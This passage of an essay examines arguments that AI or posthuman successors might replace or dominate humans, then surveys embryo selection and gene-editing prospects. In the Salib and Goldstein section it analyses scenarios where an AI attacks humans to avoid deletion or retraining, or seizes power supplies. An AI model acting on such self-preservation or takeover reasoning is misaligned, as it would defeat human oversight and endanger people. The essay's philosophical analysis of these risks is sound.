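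This condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sutton's argument. Humanity can't consent as a whole if it has no common view, and people who refuse succession will get it anyway if it is inevitable. Sutton remarks that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. That is true, but having little control is a poor reason to give up what remains, and voters can sometimes remove a government.

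Sutton's latest statements are milder. In 2026 he left the programmer John Carmack's company to start Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all." He expected the world to become more exciting for them. This is compatible with his earlier position, since people could lead interesting lives in a world they no longer controlled.

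### Serving the universe

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research company, wants humanity to think about creating a "worthy successor". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he means a being that would surpass the whole human race in what it can do, how intelligent it is and how well it can keep itself alive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value too. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) interprets Faggella as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to hold a similar view but now rejects it.

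The word "subsequently" in the definition makes moral value follow from ability, which even believers in a higher moral status find hard to show. Faggella also claims far more than they do. By McMahan's figures, a supra-person counts for about 1.1 ordinary people, whereas a worthy successor would count for more than eight billion.

Faggella's interview series asks what should come after humans. His *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence* summarizes the view of one guest, the futurist John Smart, that intelligence passes through set stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital thought. Even if Smart is right, a new stage need not remove the old one. Bacteria are still everywhere, billions of years after more complicated life evolved from simple cells.

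On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to its main software. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, although the post doesn't say humans should disappear.

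Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) argues that peace and happiness are worth having only if they serve a larger cosmic purpose, which includes creating non-biological "cosmic beings". Russell Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) asks where an obligation to serve this purpose could come from. Chu does not believe in a personal God who could command it, and few humans want what he describes. Blackford's question is hard to answer. The universe produced stars, then planets, then life, but this sequence does not oblige anyone to create what comes next.

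### Shiller's case for stepping aside

A better argument for replacement would appeal to the successors' own lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that engineers will be able to build minds with any morally important trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that they can leave out cruelty, irrational desires and ageing. He then argues as follows:

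1. It is wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who is born.
2. If so, we should also benefit future generations greatly when it costs us comparatively little.
3. Artificial beings could have much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently.
4. Humans should therefore let their species die out and leave its resources to artificial beings.

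Shiller first argues that what matters is how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be. This conclusion comes from a familiar puzzle about choices that affect who will exist. Suppose a town burns coal for a century. This changes where people work and whom they marry, so the residents who later breathe the smoke would not otherwise have existed. The coal did not make any of them worse off than they would have been, but most people still think that burning it was wrong.

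He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do", but doesn't claim that having a child would be wrong.

Shiller thinks it would be easier to design a good life from scratch than to improve humans by repairing bodies that evolved for survival. He adds that even perfect humans would need farmland and living space. Sutton's company hopes to run a large artificial mind on 20 watts, about a fifth of the energy an adult gets from food, though his co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that current technology can't do it.

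If enhanced humans could live as well as artificial beings, the remaining advantage of replacement would be that the same resources could support more beings. Many people who want future generations to live well don't think that adding more happy beings always makes the world better. They could accept Shiller's first two steps and still prefer a smaller number of enhanced humans.

Another doubt is that the end of humanity might be a serious loss to those who saw it coming, because many people care whether anyone will carry on their work or remember their family. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial beings could help, because people's lives may have more meaning if human-like lives continue after them. Artificial successors might satisfy a physicist if they finish her theory, but they may not satisfy someone who wants grandchildren. Danaher's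 reason for creating artificial offspring is also not a reason to stop having human children.

Shiller's ban on force also makes extinction unlikely. If every couple in a town of 1,000 had one child, the population would halve each generation, and about one person would remain after ten. But suppose 50 of the residents refuse to take part, have three children per couple and pass on their attitude. Their numbers would grow by half each generation and exceed 1,000 after eight. Humanity would die out only if nearly everyone agreed or somebody pressured those who didn't.

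Shiller would allow a token number of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. But if diversity were the only reason to keep them, others would decide how many humans there should be, as keepers do with pandas.

### Taking the human side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. He imagined the arrival of aliens who are wiser, fairer and better informed than we are. They want the best for everyone and conclude that this requires managing humans or removing them. Some humans might agree and help. Williams thought the other humans could refuse without finding a mistake in the aliens' reasoning, because the question for these humans would be which side they were on.

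Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. This directly challenges Sutton, who asked Patel's listeners to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". Williams would say that a person who tries this is still using human values, such as an admiration for intelligence.

Williams also denied that loyalty to humans is like racism. Racists have usually claimed that other people were stupid or dangerous, and these claims were false. "She is a human being" seems to work as a reason for helping someone without support from any such claim.

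Julian Savulescu replied in a 2009 chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" Like Hughes, he compares species with race and holds that a being's capacities are what matter. A posthuman might have those capacities to a greater degree than any human.

Savulescu is right that Williams has not found a difference in principle between favouring humans and racism. A racist who stopped inventing facts about his neighbours and said only that they weren't his kind would be more honest, but his conduct would be just as bad. "She is a human being" may also seem a complete reason only because humans have never shared a town with anyone else who could reason.

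Williams's example is persuasive for another reason. Individuals have a right not to be killed or driven out for someone else's benefit, and they don't need loyalty to a species to claim it. Suppose the aliens proposed to remove one small nation because its land would make others much happier. Its people could fight back without believing they were worth more than the beneficiaries, and nobody would call them racists.

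Loyalty can still justify smaller preferences. A father may pull his own daughter out of a river before a stranger's child, but he may not take the stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, humans might spend more on their own descendants than on a built mind's descendants, but they may not enslave the built mind if it is a person. Loyalty also has a limit when one's own side is wrong. If humans were torturing thousands of digital minds and the aliens came to free them, a decent person would help the aliens.

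### Lives that are good for humans

Agar defends human life without ranking humans above posthumans, a position he calls species relativism. Blackford explains it as the view that experiences and ways of living can be valuable for one species but not for another. People enjoy a marathon partly because they can imagine running it. A posthuman who could cover the distance in ten minutes might find the race dull, and its own sports might mean nothing to us. Agar thinks that people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now, not by those they would acquire afterwards.

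If Agar is right, Shiller can't simply rank human and artificial lives on one scale and choose the higher. But Shiller's successors are healthy, affectionate and good-humoured, and they write novels, so humans can recognise most of what makes their lives good. Agar's view is more useful against Chu's cosmic beings, whose lives nobody can picture.

Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for the view to work. People share a few basic values, such as security and love of kin, but disagree widely about others, and many resent human limits. Someone who judges by human values might therefore choose to become posthuman.

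A slow transition would make the choice easier. *Weak transhumanism* is the proposal to make a series of moderate enhancements, each starting from the level the previous generation reached. If each generation's memory were 10% better than its parents', memory would nearly double in seven generations. No parents would find their children utterly strange, but eventually nobody might remain within today's human range. Judging each step by the values of the time would not prevent this, because those values could change along with the abilities.

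Species relativism also implies that posthumans might see little loss in a world without marathons and human friendships, if these have no value for posthumans. They could still have a reason to leave humans alone, just as a man who sees no value in chasing sticks has a reason not to kick a dog that loves chasing them. But that reason comes from what matters to the dog, and Agar's relativism about good lives does not provide it.

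### Possible successors and existing people

Even if successors would have wonderful lives, this is at most a reason to create them. It doesn't justify harming existing people to make room. Suppose a town hospital uses enough electricity to run 10,000 happy artificial minds. Patients would die if the council cut the hospital's power to run them. But never building the minds would wrong no one, just as a couple wrong no one by deciding against having a child, because nobody would exist to miss the life they might have had.

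Once the minds exist, they can suffer from a lack of electricity too, and the council will have to weigh their claims. Humans who want to keep the town therefore have more freedom before they build the minds than afterwards.

All of this changes if the successors feel nothing. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, but he calls doubt about whether anyone could know this "a very reasonable stance". Intelligence and the ability to survive, which Faggella's definition emphasises, would not show that a machine is conscious. It might run the town perfectly for a million years without feeling anything. If such machines replaced humans and no other feeling creatures were left, nobody would benefit.

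A supporter might reply that replacement is still worth the risk. If artificial lives would be ten times as good as human ones, replacing humans would have the same expected value as keeping them even if there were only a one in ten chance that the machines were conscious. But replacement could also be delayed. In a future of a million years, waiting a century to learn more about consciousness would take 0.01 per cent of the time, while a mistake could be permanent. However, waiting would require every group able to build successors to hold back, and Sutton's first reason for thinking succession inevitable is that nobody can force every group to do so.

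## The view that respect depends on rough equality of power

The views described so far mostly assume that a person with a strong moral claim keeps it however weak she is. Another tradition treats justice as a set of rules that people follow because each person does better when everyone follows them. On this account, people owe justice only to those who can help or harm them. A being that could take whatever it wanted from the ordinary woman without risk would have no reason of justice to leave her alone.

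### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that its members could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them. They could own things only as long as we allowed it, and only our kindness would limit what we did to them.

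Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises, and he thinks they bind people only where they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to say who owned what. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, a drowning man may grab a plank without asking whose it is. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, so the rules are useful and people should keep them. The rules would be useless to the strong in dealing with the weaker creatures, because the strong lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

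Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that humans could become the weaker creatures Hume describes if they met a species with advanced technology. Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would then lapse even among humans. That seems doubtful, because two neighbours living under such a species could still rob each other and would still need rules about who owned what.

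The ordinary woman would not need to be as capable as the built mind to escape this category. In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier takes Hume's condition to be that a being can make others feel its resentment. The woman might meet that condition if she knew where the mind's power cables ran and could cut them.

One of Hume's own examples shows how badly people judge whether they are so much more powerful than others. Europeans' superiority over American Indians, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in this position, and Europeans then abandoned both justice and the humanity that was supposed to protect the weak. Hume also thought that men, when united, were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could usually break up the alliance. The weak may therefore have some influence when the strong disagree among themselves.

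Zagorac argues that humanity, in Hume's sense, protects the vulnerable too little, because people can sympathise with any creature that feels but act mainly for those close to them. For example, a kind master might feed such creatures every day and still sell one to pay for roof repairs.

### Bargains between unequal parties

Thomas Hobbes made a similar assumption in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people had reason to accept a government because they were nearly equal in their ability to kill one another. Even the weakest man could kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of allies. Hobbes added that if one man had irresistible power, there would be no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit.

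John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called them the circumstances of justice. They include moderate scarcity, and people whose powers are similar enough that none of them can dominate the rest. But Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their own talents or position, so nobody can use bargaining strength to get better terms. He says that giving people whatever they can extract by threats is not justice. Rough equality affects only where his theory applies, but the theory does not protect people who fall outside its scope.

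In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier relied more fully on bargaining, arguing that moral rules are the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept. Each person compares what she would have without a deal to what cooperation would add, and in simple cases the parties split the gain equally.

Suppose the ordinary woman and the built mind own neighbouring orchards. At first each could earn $40,000 a year alone, and together they could earn $100,000. They split the extra $20,000 equally, so each receives $50,000. The table shows what happens as her position gets worse.

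| Situation | She earns alone | The mind earns alone | They earn together | Her income from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are equals | $40,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 (50%) |
| The mind becomes more productive | $40,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 | $50,000 (19%) |
| Her help adds little | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,042,000 | $41,000 (4%) |
| The mind takes her orchard | $0 | $1,040,000 | $1,042,000 | $1,000 (0.1%) |
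| Her help adds nothing | $0 | $1,042,000 | $1,042,000 | $0 |

Inequality alone does not necessarily make her poorer. When the mind's output first rises, her share falls from half to less than a fifth, but she still receives $50,000. Her income collapses when she loses the orchard, because she can no longer refuse a bad offer.

Gauthier would object to that step, since he does not let people bargain with gains they made by force. But he accepts this limit because people expect to benefit from cooperating. Before the mind takes the orchard, cooperation is worth $1,000 a year to it, while the orchard is worth $40,000, so a purely self-interested mind would have no reason to accept the limit. Gauthier acknowledged that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside this kind of morality.

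### Nussbaum's reply

Martha Nussbaum thinks this exclusion shows what is wrong with the theory. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she discusses people who need a great deal of care and may never contribute as much as they receive. If justice were a bargain for mutual advantage, they would have to rely on charity. Nussbaum argues that everyone is entitled to a decent minimum of certain capabilities, such as being healthy, safe from assault and in some control of one's surroundings. People cooperate for many reasons, she says, including a wish to live justly with others.

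She has the better account of what people owe one another. A trustee who steals a baby's inheritance treats the baby unjustly even though it cannot resist, and its helplessness makes the theft worse. A follower of Gauthier could say that the baby's relatives would punish the trustee. But then stealing from an orphan whom nobody was watching would not be unjust, which is hard to believe.

However, someone can reject Hume's view of what powerful beings would owe weaker ones and still accept it as a prediction of how powerful beings would act. Nussbaum's argument will persuade people who already care about justice, but it does not explain how an artificial mind would come to care. If such a mind did not care about justice, ordinary people would have to hope that it found them useful.

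### When trade would keep humans useful

A less able worker can be worth hiring if the more able one has more valuable work to do. Economists call this comparative advantage. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrate it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) with a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. The economist Noah Smith uses the same reasoning in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people could keep good jobs even if AI did everything better.

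Alice is short of time. An AI could copy itself, but Salib and Goldstein suggest that it might still be short of computer chips. Suppose that the built mind can inspect its own servers with six minutes of chip time, while the ordinary woman takes an hour. If an hour of chip time is worth $500 in its best use, the inspection costs the mind $50, so it would gain by hiring her for anything less. If she needs to earn $20 an hour to pay for food and rent, any wage between $20 and $50 suits both of them.

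If the mind builds so many more chips that an extra hour of chip time is worth only $100, inspecting the servers itself would cost it $10. The woman would still have a comparative advantage, and the mind would still hire her for $9 an hour, but she could not live on that. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers in this position to horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car. Automation has raised average wages over the past two centuries, but Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that machines able to do all human work could reverse this.

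Her wage could also become too low if her living costs rose. If the mind were short of energy rather than chips, it would bid for the same electricity that heats her house. Even a $50 wage would not be enough to live on if her costs rose to $60 an hour. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. She could live on rent or a pension instead of a wage, but only if the mind respected her right to that income.

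Comparative advantage also compares trading with leaving each other alone. It explains why Alice hires Betty, but not why she doesn't burgle Betty's house.

### Property rights as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein try to show why an AI might prefer trade to robbery. Under present law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to be inconvenient. An AI that wanted to pursue those goals would therefore have a reason to disable humans first. They model the conflict with made-up scores:

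- If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000.
- If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.
- If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Attacking pays better whatever the other side does, so both attack and both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve this, because humans could withdraw it later and would lose whatever the AIs gained. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so a court could fine it. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves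 freely, or give them broad rights to privacy.

The calculation values a point gained in the distant future the same as one gained today. They say that dropping this assumption would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades would make peace the better choice. Suppose that the two sides trade 100 times a year and each gains 300 points a year. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, an endless series of trades is worth 6,000 points now, and peace is the better choice. At 10 per cent it is worth only 3,000, and conquest is better. The model also counts conquest as a single prize, although a victorious AI could go on earning from everything it had taken.

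Even when trade would bring more benefit than fighting, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving each side evidence that the other intends to trade. They point out that Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict, and that in one experiment Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These are good studies, but they involve people with similar abilities. The same article also describes how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent for their money, even though this stifled the country's trade.

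The greater the AI's advantage in power, the less humans could get from a peaceful deal. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that gave each half. If the AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of victory and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, it could expect 93.1 per cent from fighting, and a peaceful deal would leave humans with at most 6.9 per cent. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, humans would get nothing. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation is impossible at that extreme, where humans would have become Hume's weaker creatures, but they think that only an extraordinarily powerful AI would reach it.

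In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about very powerful AIs. If there were several of them, people could move away from one that took too much. A single superintelligence might still leave people enough to keep working, as a sensible tyrant does. Suppose farmers grow 100 tonnes of grain a year if they can keep half of it, and stop planting if they lose it all. A ruler gains more by taking 50 tonnes every year than by taking 100 once, if it values next year's grain more than half as much as this year's. Farmers could also threaten to grow only what they needed to survive unless the ruler paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape.

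This argument assumes that the superintelligence wants what people produce. If its robots could grow 200 tonnes on the same land, it would gain by removing the farmers, and the more patient it was, the more it would value the land. A lord who leaves his serfs enough seed for the spring also does not necessarily respect them. Thompson gives good reasons to think that some humans would survive under a stronger power, but they might have no rights.

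*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give each AI permanent ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. AIs would keep to the contract partly because it protected them from one another, which is a sensible reason while they are rivals. But Salib and Goldstein use computing power as their example of something humans could offer AIs in trade, and an AI that already owned enough would have less reason to buy any. Peace would then depend on whether AIs still wanted human labour, as Salib and Goldstein think it must in the long run anyway.

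### Would greater intelligence bring moral regard?

Perhaps a superintelligence would treat people well because it understood that it should. Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator. Someone who defends his conduct to his neighbours has to give reasons they could accept, and he may find that the same reasons apply to foreigners and animals. Derek Parfit hoped that people who reasoned well enough would come to agree about what matters. If there are moral truths, a mind that can solve mathematical problems that no one else could might discover them too.

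Knowing what is right might not be enough to make someone do it. Plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Eight of the fifteen officials at the 1942 Wannsee conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates. Among humans, cleverness and decency often don't go together, though no human example can show how a superintelligence would behave.

The moral truth might also be bad for ordinary people. Shiller concluded that humanity should die out, and Agar expects better reasoners to discover a moral status above ours. If either is right, humans might be safer with a mind whose moral views were mistaken.

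Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and then much of the universe into them. Its intelligence helps it find materials but gives it no reason to pursue any other goal. Hume would have agreed, since he wrote elsewhere that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

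Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, and it does not make the paperclip maker likely. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and they train AI systems on human writing, which is full of moral argument. But a system could learn from that writing what a kind person would do and still not be kind, just as a swindler can understand trust. The claim is enough reason not to rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good. Anyone who rejects it would have to explain why a mind that understands a moral reason could not remain indifferent to it.

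### Van Belle's eight principles

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight principles that a superintelligence with feelings might hold, and gives his confidence in each. He does not assume that intelligence brings morality.

| Possible principle | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|
| Treat inferior beings as you hope your own superiors will treat you | High |
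| Become more moral as you become more sentient | Low |
| Make finer moral distinctions, for example between good and bad individuals | High |
| Differ from your peers about morality more widely than humans do | High |
| Preserve other species in case they have something irreplaceable | High |
| Protect beings that might be able to suffer | High |
| Favour your parents and offspring | Low |
| Put your own kind's needs first | High |

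Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list and that its ratings are subjective. Experiments on people with power and tests of current AI systems provide only indirect evidence about parts of the list.

Several of the principles would give ordinary people little protection even if they were true. A superintelligence could preserve the species by keeping only a few thousand humans. It could protect beings that might suffer and still put its own needs first, just as Britain recognises lobsters as sentient but still allows people to eat them. If minds differed more widely in their morals, some could be far kinder than any human and others far more malicious, and one malicious mind might be enough to do terrible harm. Van Belle's doubts about family feeling also weaken the hope, which Moravec and Sutton encourage, that machines would look after humans as children look after their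 parents.

The first principle, which he calls "recurprocity", is the most interesting because it could give even a selfish superintelligence a reason to be kind. Suppose that by leaving the Earth to humans it would give up 1 per cent of everything it could otherwise have, and that it sees a 20 per cent chance of one day meeting a superior that might take everything. If its kindness to humans made that superior 10 percentage points more likely to spare it, the expected gain would be 2 per cent, twice what it gave up. If kindness raised the chance by only one point, the expected gain would be 0.2 per cent, less than it gave up.

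There is little reason to expect a large improvement. The superior might never learn how the first superintelligence had treated humans, or might not care. The superior would itself have a reason for mercy only if it expected a superior of its own. If some mind in the series were sure that nothing could ever surpass it, it would have nothing to gain from mercy. The mind before it, if it foresaw this, would have nothing to gain either, and so on back to the first superintelligence, which is deciding what to do with humans. The reason for mercy would survive only if there were uncertainty about whether a superior might appear.

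Humans are already in a similar position. Many people have believed that a god would judge them by how they treated the weak, and some were kinder because of it. Others now expect machines to surpass them within their lifetimes. But few people in either group have stopped eating animals because of these beliefs.

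## What genes, nanomedicine and brain implants could add to human ability

How much ordinary people would have to fear from enhanced neighbours depends on how far human abilities can rise. In the town described earlier, the man with altered genes learns quickly and almost never falls ill, and the woman with the implant keeps much of what she knows on a device. Nobody like them exists in 2026. The nearest equivalents are some young children whose parents chose them as embryos using a genetic score, and a few paralysed people who control computers with their brains.

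### Choosing among embryos

A couple who want a cleverer child can already pay for embryo selection, which works as follows:

1. A fertility clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. After five or six days, a few have become embryos that the clinic can transfer or freeze.
2. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. A computer adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, an estimate of how the child would compare with other people on some trait.
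4. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

Strictly speaking, this is not an enhancement, because it picks a different child instead of improving one. But a family that used it could still have more capable descendants than its neighbours.

The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

Expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × 15 IQ points × √(R²/2)

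Here n is the number of embryos. The first term is the expected gap between the best embryo and the average, in standard deviations, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, estimated from comparisons within families. The formula halves R² because siblings differ genetically about half as much as unrelated people. With R² = 0.10, ten embryos give 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5.2 points, and five give about 3.9.

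Figures from the general population would make the gain look larger. Lin (2026) explains in *What do polygenic scores really predict* that most studies compare unrelated people, among whom the scores can account for up to 18 per cent of the differences in cognitive and educational outcomes. The scores partly predict what kind of home a child will have, because parents with genes linked to doing well at school also tend to have more money. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them.

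*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, a study of twins born in England and Wales, found that the score had a correlation of 0.30 with general cognitive ability among unrelated young adults, but only 0.15 between non-identical twins. Squaring these numbers gives an R² of 0.09 for the population and about 0.02 within families. Using the population figure in the formula would give an expected gain of 4.9 points from ten embryos instead of 2.4.

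That study used an older, public score. The strongest score now in commercial use has a within-family correlation of about 0.36 with results on a thirteen-question reasoning test, based on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Such a short test is unreliable, and correcting for this raises the estimated correlation with underlying ability to about 0.45. The correction is reasonable, since underlying ability is what parents care about. But the developers keep secret exactly how the score is calculated, so outsiders cannot check the result.

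| Genetic score | R² within families | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older public score | 0.02 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Worked example | 0.10 | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Best commercial score, uncorrected | 0.13 | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Best commercial score, corrected for test error | 0.20 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

Polygenic scores have improved a good deal. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016, estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. A sceptical essay in The Infinitesimal, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assumed that no such score could predict more than 14 per cent of the variation within families, which implies a maximum gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. The best commercial score is just below that ceiling before the correction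 and above it afterwards. The essay is right that extra embryos soon add little. Even with an R² of 0.20, a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to gain 15 points.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, advertises a larger figure, a projected 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the best embryo and the worst, the best would be about 7 points above the average, which is consistent with the table. But parents who did not test their embryos would be unlikely to get the worst one.

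Most couples would gain less than the table shows. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and transfers often fail. If a couple had five embryos and each transfer had an even chance of producing a baby, they would often use their second or third choice, and the expected gain would fall from 5.5 points to about 3. Parents who gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated trait would get only about 70 per cent of the possible gain in each. The scores also work less well for many families because most of the research has involved people of Western European ancestry, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out.

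Medical geneticists have a more basic objection. Susan Klugman, a former president of their American professional college, told NPR in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of these scores, especially for traits like IQ. She also worries that parents might unknowingly select for a disease along with the trait they want. The sibling comparisons are good evidence that the best score predicts something real, but they do not address that risk. No one has compared the adult abilities of selected children with those of others, because the oldest selected children are still very young.

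### Editing many genes at once

Embryo selection is limited to the combinations of genes that two parents produce, whereas editing could add variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, 2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated the possible effect of giving an embryo two protective copies at each of ten places in its DNA, using the variants most strongly linked to several common diseases.

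| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

A single edit to the APOE gene would reduce the risk of Alzheimer's from 5 to 2.9 per cent. Selecting among embryos can already reduce it to 3.2 per cent, so editing is much better than selection only when it changes many genes.

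The model assumes that every edit succeeds and causes no other damage. It also assumes that researchers know which variants cause the disease, when often they know only that a variant is common among people who have it. If they were wrong about the two most important variants for heart disease, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. The model leaves out the way genes affect one another, and a variant that protects against one disease can raise the risk of another. A gene that is harmful today might also make little difference to people who ate differently or had better drugs.

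Visscher and colleagues list these problems themselves and say the real benefits would be smaller or the edits could do harm. In the same issue of *Nature*, critics argued in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the technology involves "considerable risk and uncertain benefits". The critics are right about the present, but the model is still useful because it shows that a few edits could have a large effect on health if the biology turned out to be favourable.

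Intelligence would be much harder to change. Visscher and colleagues did not model it, though they think editing might one day alter it. They note that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points, so replacing both copies would add at most about 0.3 points. Five such edits would add at most about 1.5 points, less than parents could gain by choosing among five embryos. Fifty would add at most about 15 points and a hundred about 30, if their effects simply added up and did no harm.

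Scientists cannot yet make anything close to a hundred edits in one embryo. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University changed two genes in the same human embryo (The New York Times, 2026). The team used base editing, which replaces single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. When the team used the older CRISPR method to repair a gene in 2020, about half of the repairs failed and some embryos lost a whole chromosome. Base editing caused no such damage, but it missed some cells, leaving mosaic embryos with both edited and unedited cells. Egli guessed that it might be possible to combine "three or four, maybe even five" edits.

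Mosaics are a serious problem because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and those cells might have the right edit while others do not. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, the Columbia paper itself calls clinical use "premature".

If gene editing becomes safe, the first edited people will probably be healthier than their neighbours but not noticeably cleverer. There might be people who almost never fall ill decades before anyone can make a person learn quickly.

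### The companies and the calendar

Several companies want to edit embryos commercially. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised their position in October, drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times*. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Two other American companies have closed without announcing a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio could not raise more money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed about where it should operate.

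Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company is testing its method for repairing faulty genes in cells and hopes to show that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks. Nucleus, which already sells embryo screening for $9,999, is paying for the next stage of Egli's research and eventually wants to sell editing too.

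Most of these companies say they want to prevent disease, but very few couples need editing for that. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that parents who might pass on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing would help only when every embryo had the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that there were fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that the technology was therefore useful only for enhancement, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted cleverer babies. He was addressing enthusiasts, but a company that had spent $30 million would have an obvious reason to seek a larger market than disease prevention.

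Estimates of when embryo editing will be ready differ widely, partly because they refer to different achievements. The last column below shows when the first edited children could turn eighteen if each estimate were right.

| Source of the estimate | What would be possible | Estimate | First adults, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Berry | Implanting edited embryos abroad, with enough money | One to two years from June 2025 | About 2045 |
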